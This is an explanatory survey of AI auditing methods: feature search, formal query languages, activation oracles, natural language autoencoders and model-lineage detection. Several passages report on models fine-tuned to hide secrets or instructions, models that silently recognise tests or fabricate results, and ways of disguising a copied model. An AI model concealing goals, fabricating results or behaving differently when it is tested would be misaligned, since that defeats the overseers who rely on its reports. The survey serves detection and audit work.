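The best-known public collection is Neuronpedia, a website where users can search over 50 million features and other internal vectors from open models. They can search the written explanations for a word such as "deception", or enter a text to see which features respond most strongly. Searching by text requires a running model and is unavailable for some collections, including Chanin's *Olmo 3 7B SAE*. Neuronpedia saves the results of these searches, so a colleague who opens the same link later sees the same numbers.

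Neuronpedia stores examples of each feature's activations rather than a full record of them. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), written by the site's founder, reports more than 60 million features and 3 billion activations, or about 50 activations per feature. The page for one Pythia-70M feature shows the label "terms related to large quantities or sizes", written by GPT-4o mini. The examples on the page come from 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each. That is about 4.2 million tokens, so something that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in them.

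Searching feature explanations works well only if the explanations are accurate. Autoencoders can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models both to write explanations and to evaluate them. Kim and colleagues point out that there is no set of correct answers to check the results against. They also describe *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, which activate another feature instead. An auditor searching for "weapons" might find a feature that responds to guns and knives but not to grenades. The scores meant to catch bad explanations also have problems, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

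Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, search activations directly, without labels. They stored 26 million activation vectors from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with its surrounding text. Given a new vector, a language-model agent retrieves the most similar stored vectors, reads their texts and proposes a shared concept. It then subtracts that concept's direction from the vector and searches again for other concepts. The method resembles DeepEverest's search for similar inputs, but it uses the whole layer, so a standard index works.

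The method identified the main concepts in a passage better than both a sparse autoencoder and the approach of *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about activations. When the stored texts contained too little legal material to describe bills in Congress, Balasubramanian and Feizi added more, whereas an autoencoder would have needed retraining. For an audit, the most useful difference may be that the agent logs its searches and the directions it found, so someone else can check how it reached its answer.

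### Why a good match can mislead

Even an exact search finds only correlations. A unit that seems to detect SQL keywords may respond to capital letters instead, and the model may not use it for anything. Large searches also produce matches by chance. If none of DeepBase's 194,560 pairs were related, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 9,700 of them as related.

DeepBase includes a check for the first problem. Suppose some units appear to detect conjunctions in the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty." The system replaces "and" with "or", another conjunction, and then with "chicken", which isn't one. If the units do detect conjunctions, "chicken" should change their activations more than "or" does. Sellam and colleagues tried the check on a network that read nested brackets, with digits marking the depth. They had trained some units to indicate when the depth was 4,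 but the check suggested that the units had only learned to recognise the character "4".

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead an auditor. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that for many neurons in BERT, an early language model, the sentences with the highest activations had a clear common theme within one dataset, but the same neuron could seem to mean something else in another. The paper recommends testing on several datasets. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model that sorted shapes but had also learned to rely on their position. The images with the highest activations did not reveal this bias, but those in the middle of the range did. DeepEverest's partitions cover the whole range, so an auditor could also retrieve such images, which a collection of only the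 top examples would not contain.

Defenders of these searches can reply that causal tests, such as ablation (switching off a unit), can follow this first step. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) looked for neurons that predict a particular next token and the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) associated with them. When the researchers ablated one of these heads, the token's probability fell, and it fell further on prompts where the head had been active.

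Searching first makes such tests practical. Ablating each of 65,536 features on 1,000 prompts would take over 65 million runs of the model, but ablating only the 20 best matches would take 20,000. However, the 20 may not include the feature that matters.

Causal tests can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites evidence that when researchers disable one component, others that are normally dormant can take over. The disabled component then looks unimportant even though the model usually depends on it. The paper also shows that changing activations along a chosen direction can alter the output by a route the model does not normally use, which makes the direction look more important than it is. A causal test is still much better evidence than a correlation, but an auditor should want more than one kind.

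### Using a search as evidence

For the internals question, a declarative search helps mainly because the request records what the investigator asked. A second auditor can rerun it with the same weights, texts and hypothesis functions, plus the same autoencoder if the units are features. DeepEverest should then return the same inputs, apart from differences caused by ties or rounding. DeepBase's scores may differ slightly if it reads the records in another order, but the user's error limit sets a tolerance for this, which was 0.025 for correlations at 95% confidence in the published tests.

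Auditors may be able to run such searches without receiving the weights. Lin says anyone can host a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and data. A laboratory could do this for its auditors, but the auditors would still need a way to confirm that the server was running the right model.

The result of a search depends as much on the choice of texts as on the software. If a laboratory reports that no feature in its model tracks deception, an auditor can repeat the search and confirm that it found nothing, but the result covers only the features that this autoencoder learned and the examples of deception that the laboratory chose. A claim that a certain feature is active whenever the model deceives a user is easier to challenge, because an auditor can collect new deceptive conversations and search for the ones where the feature is least active.

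## First-order logic, SQL and NNsight: languages for questioning a neural network

A search with DeepBase or DeepEverest covers only the inputs someone supplies. If a company claims that its controller never exceeds the maximum dose of a drug, an auditor would prefer an answer covering every possible input. *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2025) defines two logical languages for asking such questions and proves what each can express.

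### A black-box query and a white-box query

Both languages extend first-order logic, which combines conditions using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The networks are feedforward, meaning that numbers pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative total with 0. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, so the graph of a network with one input consists of straight segments.

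Take an invented dose controller with one input x and three hidden neurons, A, B and C:

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

The dose is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Suppose the maximum safe dose is 0.9. A tester who tries inputs of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gets doses of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and finds nothing wrong.

The *black-box* language gives access only to the function F, but its variables range over all real numbers. An auditor can ask whether any input leads to an unsafe dose:

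∃x (F(x) > 0.9)

Between 0 and 1, F(x) equals x, so an input of 0.95 gives a dose of 0.95 and the answer is yes. The same language can express whether a small change in the input could change the output a lot, or what minimal change would get a rejected loan application accepted.

The *white-box* language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph with weights on its connections. Its variables range over neurons instead of numbers, and it can add up values over a set of neurons. This query computes the output for a given input v:

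b(out) + Σ<sub>u</sub> w(u, out) · ReLU(w(in, u) · v + b(u))

where u runs over the hidden neurons, w is the weight of a connection and b is a bias. For v = 1.5, the calculation is:

| Neuron u | w(in, u) | b(u) | w(u, out) | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The output bias is 0, so the dose is 0.5. An engineer could use a second white-box query to find which neurons can be removed without changing this result, and the answer would be C. The black-box language cannot express that query because it cannot refer to neurons.

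### Why looking at the neurons is enough

The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues applies to ReLU networks with a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs. For every yes-or-no black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, there is a query in the white-box language, FO(SUM), that gives the same answer on all of these networks. Linear arithmetic means that the query can add variables and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. Because FO(SUM) is an abstraction of SQL, Grohe and colleagues sum up the theorem as "SQL can verify neural networks".

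This is hard to prove because the black-box query ranges over infinitely many numbers, while the white-box query ranges over only finitely many neurons. The dose controller shows how to overcome this. Its graph can bend only where a neuron switches on, at x = −b(u) / w(in, u), which gives 0, 1 and 2 for the three neurons. The doses at these points are 0, 1 and 0, and the graph is flat below 0 and above 2. The highest dose must therefore be at a bend, and it is 1. By checking three neurons, the white-box query gets the same answer as a query over all numbers.

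With more inputs, the bends become lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The proof cuts the space into cells within which F is linear and each condition in the query is either always true or always false. A short list of neurons identifies each cell. The cells form stacks, each standing on a cell with one dimension fewer. To evaluate "there exists a y", the white-box query keeps the base of every stack that contains a cell where the condition holds. It treats "for all y" as "there is no y for which this fails". After the query has removed every variable in this way, the answer is yes if a single point remains and no if nothing does.

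The white-box language can also express some properties of F that the black-box language cannot, such as the total area under the graph, which is ½ + ½ = 1 for the dose controller. To show that the black-box language cannot express this area, Grohe and colleagues consider a function with upward and downward teeth of equal size. Its total area is zero exactly when there are as many upward teeth as downward ones, and logicians already knew that first-order logic over the real numbers cannot tell whether two sets have the same number of elements.

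The theorem fails if the depth is unknown. In that case, no white-box query can test for a property that some networks' functions have and others lack, even one as simple as F(0) = 0. An FO(SUM) query can examine only a limited neighbourhood of each neuron, so a long chain of neurons that pass a number along unchanged can put the relevant parts of the network out of its reach.

### Complexity and recursion

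*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) examines how hard these queries are to answer. Answering any fixed FO(SUM) query is in TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. But deciding whether a network of arbitrary depth ever gives a non-zero output is NP-complete (and so NP-hard, like ModelHub's storage problem), even with one input and one output. If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, this problem is also in TC<sup>0</sup>.

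This is less practical than it sounds, because the number of regions grows as a polynomial in the number of neurons whose exponent is the number of inputs. One layer of 1,000 neurons can divide a ten-dimensional input space into more than 10<sup>23</sup> regions, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

Grohe also discusses a recursive extension, IFP(SUM), in which one query can evaluate a network of any depth. Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. For example, one short query squares its result at each step along a chain, and after 40 steps the answer has about 330 billion digits. A restricted version always finishes in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, it cannot express whether a network ever gives a non-zero output. Recursion therefore helps run deep networks but probably does not help verify them. It is not yet known whether the main theorem extends beyond linear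 arithmetic or to an arbitrary number of inputs.

### Putting a network into SQL

Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, tried the idea in DuckDB, an ordinary database system. They store a network in two tables, one listing the neurons with their biases and the other listing the connections with their weights. A query like this one computes the first hidden layer:

```
select e.dst, greatest(0, n.bias + sum(e.weight * i.val)) as val
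from Edge e
join Node n on n.id = e.dst
join Input i on i.in_id = e.src
group by e.dst, n.bias
```

For the dose controller with an input of 1.5, it returns 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Later layers work the same way, and a recursive query can handle all of them even when the network's depth isn't known in advance.

The demonstrations, which ran on a laptop, included recognising handwritten digits with a small standard network and finding neurons that an engineer might delete because their incoming weights are all close to zero. Running time grew in proportion to the depth and the number of inputs tested, but with the square of the layer width, because two fully connected layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million connections between them. The recursive query was faster than a fixed series of five queries on a network of known depth. A query that set each of an image's 784 pixels to zero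 in turn to see which ones mattered was too slow for interactive use, and Gerarts and colleagues had to use a Python program to run the 784 evaluations separately.

Verification, which covers all inputs, was much more limited. The team reconstructed the bends of a network that had learned a sine wave, then used SQL to compute its integral over one period, which should be 0. The method they demonstrated requires a network with one input and one hidden layer.

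This is a long way from a transformer with a trillion weights. With two 8-byte identifiers and a 2-byte weight per row, a trillion connections would take 18 TB, so storage isn't the main obstacle. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another and apply an exponential function, so the network isn't piecewise linear. Even if it were, there would be far too many regions to list. An auditor would also have to write the question as a formula, and nobody has one for "the model deceives the user".

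Formal queries could still be useful for small components, such as the probes that laboratories attach to large models. A linear probe computes a score w · h + b from an activation vector h, and the sign of the score is its verdict. The smallest change that brings the score to zero, if every number in h can move by the same amount, is

ε = |w · h + b| / Σ<sub>i</sub> |w<sub>i</sub>|

If the score is 2 and the absolute weights add up to 400, changing each number in the activation by 0.005 is enough to bring the score to zero. An auditor can calculate this exactly and conclude that the probe is fragile, although there may be no real text that produces the altered activation.

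### NNsight and NDIF: running a request on someone else's server

To examine a large transformer, researchers usually write a program that runs it on chosen inputs. With NNsight, a software library from *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the program specifies which activations to read or change. The program can run on the user's own machine or on a remote server that holds the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with the supercomputing centre NCSA, provides such servers. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can inspect and modify the internal calculations of very large open models without hosting their own copies.

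Few university groups could host the largest models themselves. NVIDIA's catalogue *Models* lists the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", or about 3 trillion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, it would take up 6 TB and fill 75 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes a national service that hosts the largest open models for many scientists to share.

Changing a model's activations makes causal tests possible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature for "Texas" that became active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have produced this answer if the first feature had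 not represented Texas. The researchers used a different tool, but an NNsight program can express the same kind of intervention.

A laboratory could offer auditors a similar service for a closed model, as it could with a private copy of Neuronpedia. The answers would cover only the prompts tried, so NNsight cannot replace a query over all inputs, but it does work on models of a realistic size.

### Activation oracles: asking in plain English

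Both kinds of request require the auditor to know where to look. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, the auditor can ask "What is the secret word?" For *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about the instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

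The tests used models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hold information that did not appear in the prompt. The oracles had never trained on activations from these models.

| Test | What the oracle had to find | Correct | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using internals |
| Secret side constraint | A hidden instruction that the model is following | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using internals |
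| PersonaQA, open models | A fact about a fictional person, such as a favourite food | About 14% | About 5% without oracle training |
| PersonaQA, Claude Haiku 3.5 | The same | 35% | No clear difference between training mixtures |

The oracle did better than earlier tools, but it was wrong about four times in five on Taboo and even more often on PersonaQA with open models. In the PersonaQA test, the fine-tuned models themselves gave the right fact over 80% of the time when asked directly. The oracle's wrong answers are also hard to spot because it was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers even when its confidence is low.

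A correct answer may not come from the model's private knowledge either. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. An auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing new from such an answer. PersonaQA guards against this by giving the model only a person's name, which may be partly why the scores are so low.

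### Natural language autoencoders: describing without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question altogether. Their method, developed at Anthropic, fine-tunes two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

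FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0. The pairs started at about 0.3 to 0.4, after initial training on summaries written by Claude, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula compares vectors and does not check whether the English is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can therefore identify an activation without explaining it, much as a barcode identifies a product without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training never requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation.

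Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example in which the text announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly mentions the Korean event but places it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

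An auditor can catch an error like that by reading the text, but researchers have to test claims about what the model was thinking indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, where a model suspects that it is being tested. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The share of flagged transcripts usually fell when the team made the prompts more realistic.

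The method flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding transcripts used for comparison, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The any-of-50 rule also magnifies errors. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, independently of each other, the rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

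Šekrst and Geld accept that the method detects some internal difference between tests and ordinary use, but say it hasn't shown that the difference is a belief. An activation that only tracked how artificial a prompt sounds would respond to the same changes in the same way. Their objection seems right, and it matters because an auditor would draw very different conclusions about the model's good behaviour if the model knew it was being tested than if it had only detected odd formatting.

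### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing used the open model Qwen3-8B to build several tests whose answers they could verify independently. In one, the model sees 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the square and ask again to see whether it caused the mistake. A judge then tries to determine this from the autoencoder's description. Neither better autoencoders nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An auditor who wants to know whether a hint mattered should remove it and run the model again.

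Another test gave the model clerical tasks it could not complete, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. The judge looked for descriptions that indicated fabrication, such as "mock license records", and flagged only about 1% of those from honest transcripts. But detection rates varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare autoencoders.

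They also tried rewarding descriptions for accuracy. Adding this reward briefly at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but when they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

### Formal answers and verbal readings as evidence

A query in FO(SUM) or SQL has one correct answer for a given network, apart from rounding, so two auditors who get different answers can find out who made a mistake. An NNsight request also defines a single computation, and its result is reproducible if the software is deterministic. In both cases, the uncertainty is about what the result means, because a well-defined query can still measure the wrong thing.

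Two auditors can get different verbal descriptions of the same activation because the verbaliser, like any language model, generates its words partly at random. They could reproduce a description exactly by keeping the activation, the verbaliser's weights, the prompt and the random seed the same, but the description could still be false. As with a sparse autoencoder, auditors would need the laboratory's own verbaliser to repeat the reading.

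Verbal readings can also help auditors look for changes between versions of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned descendants, with little loss in variance explained. An auditor could therefore use the same autoencoder before and after an update. But variance explained measures reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are equally accurate for both versions.

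For the internals question, verbal descriptions are most useful for deciding what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The evidence that another auditor could check is in these training records rather than in the descriptions.

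## Model lakes: recovering the relations between models when nobody recorded them

A parent table like ModelHub's is only useful if somebody fills it in, and most people who share models don't document the models' origins. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined over 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 36% had no model card, and many of the existing cards contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Even the informative cards often named only the original base model and left out the fine-tuned models in between. After reading 500 cards by hand, the team estimated that at most about a fifth of all models had a card naming their actual parent. For the rest, anyone looking for the parent has to infer it from the weights or from what people have written about related models.

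### Four tasks for a model lake

In their proposal for model lakes, Pal and colleagues divide the work into four tasks:

| Task | Given | Find |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A model's decision on one input | The items d in the training data D whose absence would have changed the decision most |
| Versioning | A model M<sub>t</sub> and N other models | A directed graph, with an arrow wherever one model is a version of another |
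| Search | A task Q: X → Y and candidates M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>N</sub> | The candidate that performs Q best |
| Benchmarking | A model M and a test set B | A numerical score S(M, B) |

Versioning includes a narrower question that often matters more in an audit. Given the weights θ<sub>t</sub> of one model and θ<sub>c</sub> of another, did somebody use θ<sub>c</sub>, or a version of it, to train θ<sub>t</sub>?

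If the training data is unavailable, researchers doing attribution have to ask other questions, such as which parts of the input most affected the decision. The answers can help explain the decision, but they don't show where the model learned to make it. Benchmarking is also used to measure how well methods perform the other tasks. This requires a large collection of models whose true relations researchers already know, and few such collections existed when the proposal appeared.

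Pal and colleagues sketch an audit questionnaire in which each draft answer would come with proof or an explanation of how the model meets the requirement. For example, the relevant part of the version graph could be evidence of which models this one derives from. The system could also warn that a flaw in one model may affect its descendants. Pal and colleagues propose citing a model with the version and timestamp of the graph, because the graph will change. An audit report would need the same details, or a second auditor might query a different graph and get a different answer.

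The accuracy of the drafts would depend on the evidence behind them. Pal and colleagues point out that people can deliberately write false model cards and that methods for checking cards are still at an early stage. The AICert project aims to certify that a developer trained a model with the stated algorithm and data. Participation is voluntary, and the certificate would not show whether the code or data contained a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour).

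In *Model Lake*, Garouani, Ravat and Valles-Parlangeau (2025) design a system for a single organisation that can require its staff to document their work. They object that Pal and colleagues' proposal neglects the history of the data. Their system has a data zone for collecting and cleaning datasets, an analysis zone for training and deploying models, and a governance zone for access rights and metadata. The metadata covers who did what, where, when, why and how. For a cleaned dataset, it includes who processed it, the program they used and the business reason. Whenever someone registers a new model, the system records its data, code and settings together.

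Garouani and colleagues list auditing first among the uses of these records, which could show that a team trained its model on approved data with approved methods. A frontier laboratory with such a system could answer most questions about a model's history directly. However, the laboratory would write the records itself, so an auditor would have the same reasons to doubt them as records kept in ModelDB or MLflow.

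### What a search can find

*ModelTables* (Dong, Zhong and Miller, 2025) measured how much the existing documentation can reveal, starting from a January 2025 copy of the model cards for over 1.1 million Hugging Face models. About 68% of the cards were not empty, and roughly 17% of those contained a table. It added tables from linked code pages and papers, for a total of over 90,000 tables describing about 60,000 models.

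They then tested whether a search that starts from one table can find a table about a related model. In one version, two models counted as related if one model's card linked to the other's, if one model named the other as its base, or if both named the same base. Keyword search ranked a related table first 4.7% of the time. The best method, which searched the text around each table by keywords and then by meaning, did so 45.7% of the time. That is far better than chance, since only 0.19% of all pairs counted as related, but the top result was still wrong more than half the time. The test also relied on relations that developers had declared, so it would have counted a correct match to an undeclared relative as an error.

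*ModelLakeFishing* (Liu, Dong and Miller, 2026) searches a collection of 3,016,439 models. The user names a dataset, a task and a measure of success, and the system suggests ten models without running any of them. The system starts from a graph of past test scores, similarities between datasets and declared parent models. A neural network trained on this graph places models and queries in the same space, with suitable models close to the query. The system retrieves the 1,000 nearest models, then reorders them using their past results on the same task with other datasets.

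To test the system, Liu and colleagues hid all the scores for certain datasets and checked whether its ten suggestions included the model with the highest hidden score. The suggestions included that model for 29.7% of queries, compared with 31.7% when the system scored every model in the collection. Once the query had a position, the search usually took less than a millisecond. The system depended heavily on past results on the same task, and in one of three splits of the data, leaving them out reduced the success rate from 33.2% to 12.1%.

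At least 92% of the models had no recorded score, so the "best" model is only the best of those that somebody tested. If a regulator asked which open models were most capable of a dangerous task, an untested model could be more capable than all ten models the system suggested. The system also can't identify a parent model that the developers didn't declare, because its lineage data comes from them.

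### Inferring a family tree from weights

The method of Horwitz and colleagues ignores documentation and compares the weights. Like delta encoding, it relies on the fact that fine-tuned models stay closer to their parents than to unrelated models. The distance between models u and v is

ℓ(u, v) = (1/L) · Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖u<sub>l</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>‖

where u<sub>l</sub> and v<sub>l</sub> are the weights of layer l, and L is the number of layers. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, changes each layer by adding a matrix of low rank, meaning one built from a small number of independent patterns. For LoRA models, the method uses the rank of the difference as the distance.

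Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how heavily a set of numbers is affected by extreme values:

k(u) = Σ<sub>l</sub> E[(u<sub>l</sub> − μ<sub>l</sub>)<sup>4</sup>] / (E[(u<sub>l</sub> − μ<sub>l</sub>)<sup>2</sup>])<sup>2</sup>

where μ<sub>l</sub> is the average weight in layer l. They found that kurtosis rose almost steadily during broad training, such as pre-training, and fell during fine-tuning for a narrow task. If one of two models is a narrow fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. Their explanation is that a narrow task needs less varied weights, but they offer this only as an intuition.

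Suppose an auditor has three fine-tuned models, A, B and C. The distances, invented for this example, are 4 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 6 between A and C. The shortest connections run through B, but this leaves three possible histories: A led to B and then C, C led to B and then A, or B is the parent of both. Suppose the kurtosis is 9.1 for A, 8.4 for B and 7.9 for C. The method adds a penalty, here set to 1, to any arrow that runs from lower to higher kurtosis:

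| Parent → child | Distance | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B → A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B → C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C → B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A → C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C → A | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The chain A → B → C has a total weight of 7. The tree with B as the parent of both A and C has a total weight of 8, the chain C → B → A has 9, and every other tree has at least 10, so the method chooses A → B → C. With more models, a standard algorithm finds the lowest-weight tree without listing every tree.

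If a small error made A's kurtosis 8.3, the method would make A a child of B. The user also has to specify whether each model came from broad or narrow training, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two cases. If all three labels were wrong, the method would choose C → B → A. A developer who misdescribed the training could therefore make a copy look like the original.

### How accurate the trees are

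Horwitz and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers they had fine-tuned themselves, most with about 86 million weights. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction.

| Collection | Models | Correct links |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varied ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA with a single rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
| Mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 105 | 83% |
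| One tree with five generations | 121 | 79% |

Each collection of 105 models contained five unrelated families, and the method separated them perfectly, although the team had given it the number of families. The paper gives the result for the mixture as 83% in its table but 90% in its text. In another collection, setting 90% of the weights to zero reduced accuracy only from 89% to 85%. The method also recovered all but one link among five published versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

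The method assumes that every model has a single parent, but people also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated base models and identified both parents of every merged model. People usually merge related fine-tuned models, however, and because these have similar weights, the parents would probably be harder to identify.

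Large collections are also slow to process. Computing the distances between 10,000 simulated models took about five minutes on a CPU, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so three million models would take most of a year. An auditor comparing only a few suspect models wouldn't have this problem.

### Testing one suspected parent

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, deal with a dispute over two models. The owner of model P suspects that model C derives from it. The test requires the weights of both models and the starting weights θ<sub>0</sub> from which somebody trained P. It combines them into a third model:

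θ<sub>Δ</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + θ<sub>P</sub> − θ<sub>C</sub>

The difference θ<sub>P</sub> − θ<sub>C</sub> is the reverse of the change made by fine-tuning. If C descends from P, the knowledge retained in C and the knowledge represented by the third model should together match the knowledge in P. To check this, the method runs all three models on the same probe inputs and turns their responses into vectors. A small network, trained on known parents and children, combines the vectors for C and the third model. The score measures how closely the direction of the combined vector matches that of the vector for P, with 1 for a perfect match.

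In families of small image classifiers, direct children typically scored about 0.85, grandchildren 0.55 and great-grandchildren 0.4, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Shang and colleagues also tested language models from Hugging Face. They detected 97% of related pairs in a family based on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% in one based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with false alarms for 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs, respectively. An earlier method, Neural Phylogeny, detected about 80% of related pairs in both families, with false alarms for 33% of unrelated pairs in the Llama family and 21% in the Qwen family.

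The Llama collection had only 27 models, so its percentages come from few independent cases. Llama's weights from before training were also unavailable, so Shang and colleagues used the published Llama model as θ<sub>0</sub> and tested for descent from its fine-tuned children. These tests do not show that the method could prove descent from Llama itself.

By the paper's theorem, every true descendant satisfies the matching condition. To argue that no other model can, the paper assumes that unrelated models lack the necessary structure, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, checking 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 20, so the test is better for following up a particular suspicion than for searching a whole collection.

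### Disguised descent

A company that has copied a model has reasons to hide it. Shang and colleagues tried several disguises:

| Disguise | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Setting 10% of weights to zero, then fine-tuning | 98–99% of image classifiers still detected |
| Setting 50% of weights to zero | Much weaker for language models, but the models also became much worse |
| Adding random noise of up to 15% of the average weight size | Little effect |
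| Fine-tuning on the probe questions with another model's answers | Language models harder to detect |
| Distillation into a small image classifier | 36–76% detected |

New probe questions should defeat the fourth disguise. Distillation is harder to counter because it trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs, so the copy inherits no weights. To allow a comparison, the team distilled the copy back into a model with the parent's architecture. This detected 76% of the best copies. The paper calls that result almost perfect, but it misses about one in four. Even the best copies reached only 65% accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, so the experiment did not cover a high-quality imitation. The paper also mentions merging as a possible disguise but gives no separate result for the Qwen models made by merging.

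A copier could also disguise a copy by reordering the network's hidden units, which takes almost no effort and leaves its outputs unchanged. Both this test and the tree method subtract weights position by position, so a reordered copy would probably appear unrelated to the original. An auditor could try to match up the units first, but neither method includes that step.

### Marking a model in advance

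A developer who expects a model to be copied can hide a mark in its weights before releasing it. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets each successive contributor add a 32-bit mark. The contributor's secret key selects a group of weights for each bit and assigns each weight in it a plus or minus sign. The bit is 1 if the signed sum of the group's weights is positive and 0 otherwise.

To store a 1 in the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 with the signs +, − and −, the program first computes 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2. The sum is already positive, but later training could easily push it below zero, so the program changes the weights to 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, which raises the sum to 0.5. Real groups are much larger, and several layers carry copies of each bit.

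The team tested the marks on OPT language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. After three rounds of full fine-tuning, with a new mark added after each round, all four marks were intact. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left each mark more than 90% correct. Fine-tuning with very large weight adjustments reduced this to about 78%.

Zhang and colleagues accept a mark if at least 75% of its bits match. A wrong key passed in one of 200 trials, which is close to chance, since random guesses would match 24 or more of 32 bits about 0.35% of the time. A longer mark would make accidental matches rarer, and the team also recovered 512-bit marks.

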